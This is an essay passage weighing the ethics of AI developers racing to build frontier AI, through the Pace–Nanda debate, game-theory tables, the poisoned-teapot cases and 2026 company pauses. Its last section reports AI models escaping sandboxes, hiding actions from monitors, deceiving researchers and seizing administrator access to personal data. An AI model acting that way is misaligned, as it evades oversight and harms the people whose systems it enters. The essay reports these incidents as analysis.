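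Others want a mass movement to pause AI. That means working with Steve Bannon on the right and Bernie Sanders on the left, welcoming people whose only objection is to a data centre near their homes, paying for short videos, and chanting slogans outside company offices. Some people who work with the companies suspect that this breaks a moral rule too, because organisers can't fully control who turns up, including people who want violence. Alexander replies that there is no functioning norm against mass politics. But he thinks it would be bad if the pause movement became as unscrupulous as the worst existing movements, even though this would break no norm. He wonders whether the standard should be to do no worse than average, or no worse than one's direct opponents, and concludes that neither side is breaking a moral rule at present.

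Standards like these are risky when applied to AI companies. A developer that promises only average care can relax its precautions whenever its competitors do. The exception for broken norms also favours later companies, because once the first company builds something dangerous, the others can say the norm was already broken.

The commenter on *Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs* who said that rules exist to override people's calculations also said that someone whose beliefs take him far enough from a rule should think of himself as having left the group it coordinates, and perhaps joined another with a looser version. This makes the drawback of an exception clearer, because if Firm A decides that the rule against building has an exception for careful developers, it has joined a group that includes every developer who thinks of itself as careful.

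### The argument over racing to extinction

The same question came up in 2025 in a long and sometimes bad-tempered discussion on LessWrong. In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, Samin told Anthropic's employees to stop deferring to Dario Amodei on politics. He argued that nobody at the company had a credible technical plan for controlling an AI much smarter than people. He wrote that in any other safety-critical field, ordinary professional ethics would stop people from shipping the most advanced technology if their own chief executive gave it a double-digit chance of causing human extinction.

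Someone replied with a version of the risk-reduction argument, in which an employee puts the chance of doom at 15% if Anthropic builds human-level AI and 30% if another company does. They added that trying to stop everybody might be better, but might also be hopeless. A critic answered that the comparison makes sense only if Anthropic builds it first and the other companies then don't build their own. Another answer was that people who believe these figures should say so and ask the US government to prevent everyone, including themselves, from building it.

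Ben Pace, an administrator of LessWrong, rejected the comparison altogether. His profile says that it is wrong to cause the end of the world directly, "even if you are fatalistic about what is going to happen". In the discussion he defended a plain rule against racing toward an extinction-level event. The others call his main opponent Neel, who is evidently Neel Nanda, the leader of a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of AI models.

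Nanda at first thought he and Pace just disagreed about morality, because he would strongly favour any action that lowered the probability of extinction. Pace answered that he too judges things by their consequences in the end, but wants firm rules because people can't work out all the consequences of what they do. For example, if an assassin about to kill two people offers to spare one in exchange for you killing the other, Pace thinks the state should still prosecute you for murder if you accept.

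Pace also argued that the best place for a firm rule is often easy to see afterwards. Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, might regret particular deals or political manoeuvres, but Pace would say he shouldn't have taken his customers' deposits. If AI systems one day kill everyone, Pace expects the clever strategists to discuss how someone should have handled Washington or Beijing, whereas he would say nobody should have raced to build the systems.

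Nanda objected that this only moves the disagreement from the consequences of an act to the consequences of a rule. The rule against murder works because nearly everyone accepts it, and anyone who breaks it damages something that protects us all. If Anthropic stopped, he expected the other companies to carry on. He added that ordinary morality already has exceptions for consent, self-defence and war, and he didn't think a country should give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. He proposed another exception for cases where a disaster may well happen anyway. If you believe, even after allowing for your own biases, that you can make the disaster less likely, you may do so by means that add some risk of their own.

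Pace asked whether Nanda would start murdering or lying if the people around him did. Pace compared the AI companies to political factions whose supporters want to commit genocide. He said the existence of two such factions doesn't make it right to found a third whose supporters want the same thing but whose leaders are wiser. Nanda said he would be entirely comfortable founding the third faction if it made genocide less likely.

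Pace then described two kinds of company that he might tolerate:

- One would announce loudly that it was building a potential doomsday machine and that the public should shut its whole industry down, and would lobby and advertise seriously for this.
- The other would promise never to develop or release frontier capabilities, its staff would promise not to do so elsewhere, and it would use its position to warn the public.

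He later edited his comment to call these "only morally murky" rather than acceptable, and said that no existing project resembled either. Nanda replied that they now disagreed only about how good the reasons for building had to be. If good enough reasons could justify building, you have to think about the consequences after all.

A third participant suggested that the loud company comes closer to asking for consent, since it gives society the chance to stop it. Nanda found this much more reasonable. He was happy to hold Anthropic to a standard of acting in ways that would leave the world much better off if every company did the same. Another participant complained that Nanda had still missed the basic idea, that people shouldn't trust their own calculations when considering whether to cross such a line.

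Nanda is right that a rule defended by its results must be judged by its results. But the results of a rule against racing are easier to check than the effect of Anthropic's participation. Historians and outside experts can study how well such a rule has worked for other weapons and technologies. Anthropic has the most information about whether its participation lowers the risk by a few points, and also the most to gain. Pace's first exception takes account of this, because a company that campaigns for its own closure is at least giving up part of the gain. Anthropic doesn't meet his condition, because Amodei asks for regulation and a slower pace but considers a halt undesirable.

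One participant in the discussion doubted that the public would share Pace's view and predicted worldwide riots if people understood the risk, since the common intuition is that "it's not okay to risk extinction, period", however small a company's share. Another asked why nobody had rioted against the inventors of nuclear weapons.

### Two firms that each think they are the careful one

Nanda's exception can go wrong even if everyone who uses it is sincere. The table gives the total risk of catastrophe for each combination of choices by Firm A and Firm B. As before, the figures are invented. The 17% and 20% come from the reduced-risk case, and the 2% is the risk from everyone else if both firms stay out.

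| | Firm B abstains | Firm B builds |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A abstains | 2% | 20% |
| Firm A builds | 12% | 17% |

If Firm B builds, Firm A lowers the risk by building too. If Firm B abstains, Firm A raises the risk from 2% to 12% by building. So if only the total risk matters, Firm A should build only if it expects Firm B to build.

Suppose Firm B will build with probability *p*, whatever Firm A does. The expected risk is then 12 + 5*p* if Firm A builds and 2 + 18*p* if it doesn't, so building is better only when *p* is above 10/13, or about 77%. If the harm Firm A causes counts 1.2 times as heavily, *p* must be above 92%. So the premise that others will build anyway has to be nearly certain, not just probable.

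Suppose Firm B also thinks of itself as the careful one. In its version of the table, the risk is 12% if it builds alone and 20% if Firm A does. Each firm expects the other to build, so both build, and the risk is 17%. Yet both would have preferred that neither build, which by either firm's estimates would have reduced the risk to 2%. With 8 billion people alive, that 15-point difference is 1.2 billion expected deaths. Each firm was right that the other would build, partly because the other expected the same of it.

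Since the firms can't each be more careful than the other, at least one must be wrong, and perhaps both are. If either firm building alone would create a 16% risk, and both building would create a 17% risk, then whichever enters second raises the risk while believing that it is lowering it.

In the table, a firm that trusts the other to abstain has no wish to build, so the problem is one of trust. This differs from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners does better by confessing whatever the other does, though both would do better if neither confessed. But profits and prestige can turn the firms' problem into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each firm values these benefits of building as highly as avoiding *g* points of risk. If *g* is above 10, each will want to build even when the other stays out. If *g* is also below 15, both still prefer that neither build. Each would then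 break an agreement that it wanted to exist, even if it trusted the other to keep it.

The calculation so far assumes that Firm A's decision has no effect on Firm B, and Pace and Nanda disagree about whether that is true. Pace couldn't think of a company that had shut down a multi-billion-dollar business for fear of causing extinction. He expected that if Anthropic did so, the public would take the danger far more seriously and employees elsewhere would become frightened. Suppose Firm B will certainly build if Firm A does, but Firm A's refusal has a probability *r* of persuading Firm B to refuse as well. Refusing then gives an expected risk of 20 − 18*r*. On these numbers, Firm A should refuse if *r* is above one in six, because the expected risk is then below 17.

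### The same reason, used several times

The history of the leading companies looks much like the case of two firms reasoning from the same table, though more than two were involved. Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, said in 2011 that he considered AI the greatest risk of the century. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. Altman and Musk helped found OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit that would develop AI for everyone's benefit.

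Some of OpenAI's senior researchers, including Amodei, then left and founded Anthropic in 2021 to take safety more seriously. Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018 and become one of its fiercest critics, founded xAI in 2023 and presented it as a safer alternative.

OpenAI's founders worried mainly that one powerful company would control AI, and they promised openness. Anthropic's founders worried that AI might escape control, and they argued that research on its dangers requires access to the most advanced models. But both groups accepted that somebody would build powerful AI, and they trusted themselves more than the existing leader. Critics of Anthropic say that founding a safety-minded company that went on to compete on capabilities shortened the time available to prepare by more than its safety work could make up for.

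That is hard to prove. It is easier to see that each new company made the next founder's main premise, that others would build advanced AI, more plausible. When Altman wrote his email, the main evidence for it was Google. By 2021 the evidence was Google and OpenAI, and a founder today can point to half a dozen companies.

Oddly, Alexander's exception for broken norms would excuse Anthropic more readily than OpenAI, and xAI more readily than either, because the norm had broken down further by the time each later company was founded. A defender of the early founders could fairly reply that no norm existed in 2010 or 2015, because most scientists thought human-level AI was too far off to need one.

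### Rivals who race regardless

Joe Carlsmith, whose reasons for joining Anthropic depended heavily on what its competitors would do, replies to the comparison with the prisoner's dilemma that the argument for cooperating is strongest when the two players are alike. If your opponent reasons exactly as you do, you can expect him to reach the same decision, so you should choose the decision that would be best if both of you made it. But some of Anthropic's rivals don't reason the same way and would race whatever it did, so a company that holds back may only be giving them the lead.

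Suppose the table includes such a rival, Firm C, which will build regardless and is further behind, so that if Firms A and B both refuse, the risk is 14% instead of 2%. Firm A's refusal then lowers the expected risk only if its chance of persuading Firm B is better than even, rather than better than one in six. If Firm C alone would produce a risk of 17% or more, Firm A's refusal would not lower the expected risk even if it were certain to persuade Firm B.

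Much depends, then, on how dangerous the remaining developers would be if the leaders stopped. A commenter on Samin's post thought human-level AI might arrive five to ten years later if Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind all stopped. He pointed to OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Many groups had been experimenting with similar methods, but it took OpenAI's impressive demonstration to persuade them to spend heavily on them. Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months seems to count against him, but Chinese developers may have moved that fast partly because they were following leaders who didn't stop.

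Carlsmith's reply also doesn't remove the symmetry between developers who do reason alike. Anthropic may be right that a reckless rival won't listen and still have every reason to think that OpenAI or DeepMind might. His reply is about particular rivals at a particular time, so it needs checking. William Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years, made such checking one of his *Principles for the AGI Race* (2024), where AGI means AI that can do most of what a person can. He wanted developers to keep their information about the race accurate, weigh how bad an opponent's victory would really be, and seriously try alternatives before racing. He also held that nobody should impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of a net benefit, and that people who make such decisions should seek the broadest legitimate authority they can get.

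Information about rivals matters because a project that people join to beat a rival can easily continue after that reason has gone, as the Manhattan Project did. Many of its scientists joined because they feared that Nazi Germany would build an atomic bomb first. When it was clear by late 1944 that Germany had no serious bomb programme, the physicist Joseph Rotblat concluded that he no longer had a reason to be there, and left. Almost all of his colleagues stayed, and the United States finished the bomb and used it against Japan, which had no prospect of building one in time.

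### Promises to hold back

If firms are caught in something like the two-firm table, the natural remedy is for each to promise to stop if the others do. Some people worried about AI have suggested an open letter modelled on crowdfunding. Companies and governments would pledge to shut down their AI programmes only once enough others had pledged the same, so nobody would risk stopping alone.

Biology has an encouraging precedent. In 1974 leading molecular biologists called on their colleagues to hold off on certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers largely complied until participants at a conference at Asilomar in California worked out precautions the following year. But those scientists belonged to a small field, had little money at stake and could mostly see what the others were publishing. An outsider would find it much harder to become 95% sure that DeepMind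 had suspended its most advanced work.

OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter that if a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. This is close to what the table calls for, but OpenAI decides whether a competitor qualifies, and it has never stopped competing with Anthropic on these grounds.

Anthropic made a stronger promise in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023. It said it would pause the development of more powerful models if its safety measures had not kept up, regardless of what other developers did. Critics accused the company of quietly weakening later versions, and in February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped the unilateral pledge. Semafor and Transformer reported that, under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a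 significant lead over its competitors.

Carlsmith's argument supports the company's reason for the condition, which is that a developer that pauses alone may just lose its influence to someone worse. But it is strange to make the promise depend on a lead, because the margins between the top companies have mostly been small. The condition will seldom hold, and it is least likely to hold in a close race, when the temptation to skimp on testing is greatest. It also gives competitors no reason to stop. If Firm A offers to stop if Firm B does, Firm B can bring about the 2% outcome by accepting. But if Firm A promises to stop only if it is far enough ahead, Firm B gains nothing by slowing down and may lengthen Firm A's lead.

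Amodei's September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, moves back towards a promise that depends on what others do. According to the news agency ANI, he set out three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Altman agreed that the industry needs to pace itself and promised that OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators.

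In the two-firm table, each firm builds because it can't be sure that the other won't. Outside evaluators working inside both firms could tell each what the other is doing, if they were allowed to report on the size and timing of training runs as well as the safety of finished models. That would make the first step more useful than it looks, although evaluators don't slow anything down by themselves.

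The second step has made less progress. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested a few days later that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, ETV Bharat reported. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. None of those measures limits how fast companies may develop AI. OpenAI paused some of its training that summer and autumn because of incidents with its own systems, not under an agreement with its competitors.

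## What a developer owes for danger it has already added

The promises and pacts companies discuss mostly concern systems they haven't built yet. But the leading developers have been selling models, publishing methods and pushing one another to move faster for years, and some of the danger people face today comes from that work. If Firm A has been in business for a while, it isn't like a bystander who sees a stranger drowning, because Firm B may have learned from Firm A how to build its dangerous system.

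Suppose Firm A stops building today, but something it did five years ago later helps cause a catastrophe that the firm could still have prevented. It isn't obvious whether the firm's failure to prevent the catastrophe is more like killing or letting die.

### The poisoned teapot

The philosopher Jason Hanna studies this problem with a story that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. In the morning, a woman puts a lethal dose of poison in a teapot that a man drinks from every afternoon. She can still warn him, and if she doesn't, he will die.

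If he dies, she has killed him. But it seems wrong to say that she kills him by keeping quiet, since she did the killing in the morning. Hanna says that by keeping quiet she fails to prevent her earlier behaviour from being a killing, and so allows herself to have killed.

Ingmar Persson gives a case in which the harmful act has not yet happened. A woman with her finger on the trigger of a gun feels a spasm starting. Unless she suppresses it, the gun will go off and kill a man called Vic. This is Bennett's story of Henry and the alarm with a deadlier result. Persson says that if she doesn't suppress the spasm, she lets herself kill.

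Hanna tests how serious such failures are with a case in which the poisoner has time either to warn the man she poisoned or to save five strangers from drowning, but not both. Someone who had nothing to do with the poison should save the five, but it seems the poisoner must warn her victim, so her silence is worse than ordinary letting die.

Now suppose five people are about to drink the tea, and she can reach them only by driving over an innocent person who lies unconscious on a narrow mountain path. It seems that she may not do this. If letting the five drink were as bad as killing them now, she would be choosing between killing one and killing five, and she should drive on. The man who can stop his own bomb only by killing a sixth person is in much the same position. The duty to undo one's own harm therefore seems stronger than the duty to help strangers and weaker than the duty not to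 harm anyone.

These judgements imply surprisingly large weights in the rough model where harm done has weight *w* and harm merely allowed has weight 1. Let *u* be the weight on harm from someone's own earlier act that she fails to prevent. If she must save one of her own victims before five strangers, *u* is more than 5. If she may not kill one person to save five of her own victims, *w* is more than five times *u*, so it is more than 25. Yet the bystander may turn the trolley only if *w* is below 5. No single set of weights fits all these judgements, so I wouldn't rely on the exact figures, but the order of the three duties seems right.

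### Why it matters who made the danger

Persson thinks this puts defenders of the doctrine of doing and allowing in an awkward position. If they say that what you are doing now matters most, they can explain why the poisoner may not drive over the person on the path, but not why she must warn her victim before saving five strangers, and Persson sees no reason why the present should be so important. If they say instead that the difference between your own agency and everything outside it matters most, they can explain why she must warn her victim, but not why she may not drive over the person on the path. Persson also finds "an air of repulsive moral self-indulgence" in caring more about the rights you violate yourself than about everyone's.

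The charge of self-indulgence seems unfair to the poisoner. If a neighbour could reach the man sooner, she should send the neighbour, even though she would then have no part in the rescue. The drowning strangers need help just as badly as the man does, but she owes him the warning because she poisoned his tea, and she has done nothing to them.

It is harder to explain why timing matters. Hanna's *Doing, Allowing, and the Moral Relevance of the Past* (2015) describes cases in which common sense requires someone to stop a threat she started recently before one she started longer ago. If her duty comes from having started both threats, the dates should be irrelevant.

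In *Letting Climate Change*, Unruh argues that cases of letting oneself do harm are less contrived than they look. People who decide whether to limit the warming from their own past emissions are deciding whether to let themselves do harm. She places such cases in a larger group in which a long causal chain connects an agent to a harm in more than one way, and says they often arise when the victims belong to future generations. She thinks deontologists should treat letting oneself do harm as an unusual kind of allowing harm, and add a separate argument for why one's own agency matters.

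Much of the harm from AI developers' past work, if there is any, is still to come, as with companies that emit carbon dioxide. Emissions are easier to make up for, though. A company that emits a tonne and promptly removes a tonne from the air leaves the climate about as it was. But if Firm A adds a point of risk and then pays for research that removes a point of risk from Firm B's system, Firm A's own system is still as dangerous as it was before the research.

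### Stopping, staying and paying

Someone who has poisoned a cup of tea doesn't make it safe by putting the bottle away. Similarly, Firm A can stop building without doing anything about the danger it has already added. Its past work gives it a duty to deal with that danger. This duty is separate from the constraint against adding more danger, which gives the firm its reason to stop.

The two duties are compatible. If Firm A closed overnight, there might be nobody to monitor the models its customers use, repair their faults or guard them against theft. A power company that shuts down a nuclear reactor still has to look after the fuel. Firm A could likewise stop training more capable models and keep enough staff to look after the old ones. A company's claim that it can't responsibly walk away is therefore a good argument against closing, but it doesn't show that the company should train another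 model.

A developer may also pay someone else to do the work, if that person can do it. It makes no difference to the man with the teapot whether the poisoner warns him herself or pays a messenger who reaches him before he drinks. But if she gives a fortune to the lifeguards and lets him drink his tea, she has helped other people instead of the one she endangered. Compensating someone means leaving them no worse off than if the harm had never happened, and nobody can do that for the dead. A developer that expects its systems to cause a catastrophe therefore has to spend the money beforehand.

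Firm A may owe something even if it acted in good faith, because a debt doesn't always depend on blame. In an example by the philosopher Joel Feinberg, a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into an empty cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. He was right to do it, but he still owes the owner for the furniture. *Reparative justice* (2018) argues more cautiously that repair shifts the burden of an unjust harm from the victims to those who caused it or were complicit in it. On that account, whoever owes repair must have been at fault to some extent, but repair needs less justification than punishment does.

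Hanna's first test suggests that Firm A should deal with its own danger before anyone else's. That is plausible for a disaster that would hit one country's hospitals, where different systems endanger different people, but less plausible for extinction. Suppose that with the same money Firm A could remove either one point of risk that it created or three points that Firm B created. Each of the 8 billion people would prefer the second option. If the poisoner saves the five strangers instead of her own victim, the victim can complain, but I can't see who could complain if Firm A removes Firm B's three points.

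### Building as repair

A developer that accepts all this might argue that it should keep building because it helped start the race, so it owes the world a safer one, and it can make the race safer only by staying at the frontier.

The argument is strongest if the man has already drunk the tea and has a 20% chance of dying. The poisoner has an experimental antidote that would lower this to 17%, although it sometimes kills people itself. If there is nothing better, she should offer it, and she owes it to him because she poisoned him. The antidote endangers only the man it is meant to save, whereas the person on the mountain path was in no danger until the poisoner came along. If the catastrophe would be extinction, Firm A's next model is more like the antidote than the mountain path case.

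Even so, her guilt gives her no extra authority over the man. If he is awake, she has to ask him before giving him an antidote. If a doctor has a safer one, she should step aside. And she must not poison more tea to pay for her research, even if the research is excellent.

In the rough model, Firm A's earlier work strengthens its case for building, but not by much. Suppose that 6 of Firm B's 20 points of risk exist only because of that work, and that Firm A would remove those 6 and 7 others by continuing to build. Stopping then scores 14 + 6*u*, where *u* is the weight on letting yourself have done harm. Building still scores 10*w* + 7, so it is better when *w* is below 0.7 + 0.6*u*. Letting yourself have done harm presumably can't count for more than doing it, so *u* is at most *w*, and building can be better only if *w* is below 1.75, compared with 1.3 without the debt. Someone who accepts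 Hanna's second test, which makes *w* more than five times *u*, will never find that building is better.

It is also suspicious that a developer's permission to continue should grow with the danger it has added. On this argument, Firm A would have a better reason to carry on if it had been more reckless. Its next model would then add to the danger, which would become a reason to build the one after that.

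Some kinds of repair may require frontier models, since dangerous behaviour sometimes appears only in the most capable systems. But Firm A can study the models it already has, and it would need a separate argument for building the next one.

### What the companies did in 2026

In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted their work for safety reasons. Some of what they did removed existing danger, but most of it only delayed adding more.

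After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. This kind of training rewards a model for doing well at tasks. OpenAI said in August that its standards for monitoring, alignment and security had to stay ahead of the risks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that the company's largest planned run was still on hold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, that run restarted on 28 August. GPT-6 Astra came out a few days later.

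A second pause began in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found routes to the live internet through previously unknown flaws. The company repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

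This second pause led to some repair. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI found and disclosed a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and that updated versions have since been released. During a longer review, OpenAI also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. That is close to warning the man about his tea. But METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found that agents could hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting the safeguards on its production systems, but they said they hadn't verified this.

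In late September OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model had tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests. OpenAI said it wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". But Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so the public got a newer Astra two to seven weeks later than planned. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released to the public with a "high" rating for its ability to speed up the development of AI. OpenAI extended its monitoring and tightened its filters because of such ratings.

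Cancelling a release protects people from a model's users, and from mistakes the model makes while working for those users, but not from the company's own use of the model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the July attack mainly to a research model that only OpenAI's staff could use.

Anthropic also paused some of its training, as Mills and Sabin (2026) reported on 1 September in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. UA.News' *Anthropic halted AI model training for over a month* gives more detail from the document the company filed before selling shares to the public. Four models had reached other people's computer systems during tests that should have had no web access, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. One found a stored password, gave itself administrator privileges and gained access to someone's personal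 data. Anthropic suspended its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the settings in which models practise tasks, and some cybersecurity tests. It also notified everyone affected.

At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he said no particular incident had caused the delay and that it would last longer if the company wasn't satisfied by January. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) noted that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work.

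Amodei called six weeks substantial in such a close race. But METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at certain well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If all that work had stopped for six weeks, the company would still make nearly 1.8 times as much progress in a year as it did before. The delay also did not obviously do it much harm with investors, who had just put $81 billion into its share offering. The share price rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though one day's trading is weak evidence. A company with that much money could pay for a lot of repair without another model, although its new shareholders probably expect one.

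| Step | New danger it avoids | Existing danger it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing training | That of a more capable model, while the pause lasts | None by itself |
| Cancelling a release | Misuse and accidents outside the company | None from earlier models |
| Notifying organisations that agents broke into | None directly | Some, if they act on the warning |
| Repairing flaws in widely used software | None directly | Some, including danger from other companies' agents |
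| Guarding stored models better | Theft of future models | The risk that someone steals existing ones |
| Withdrawing a model from the company's servers | Further misuse by customers | Most of what that model adds, but not what competitors learned from it |

A company can take the last step only if it has kept control of the model. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. If the weights stay on the developer's servers, the developer can switch the model off or limit who uses it, and a government can intervene too. In 2026 the US government restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks, then lifted the restrictions, as CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions* reports.

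Nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved, and within about a week someone had posted them online. People with a copy can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. A developer that regrets publishing weights can still withhold the next set, warn people about what the model can do and help them defend themselves.
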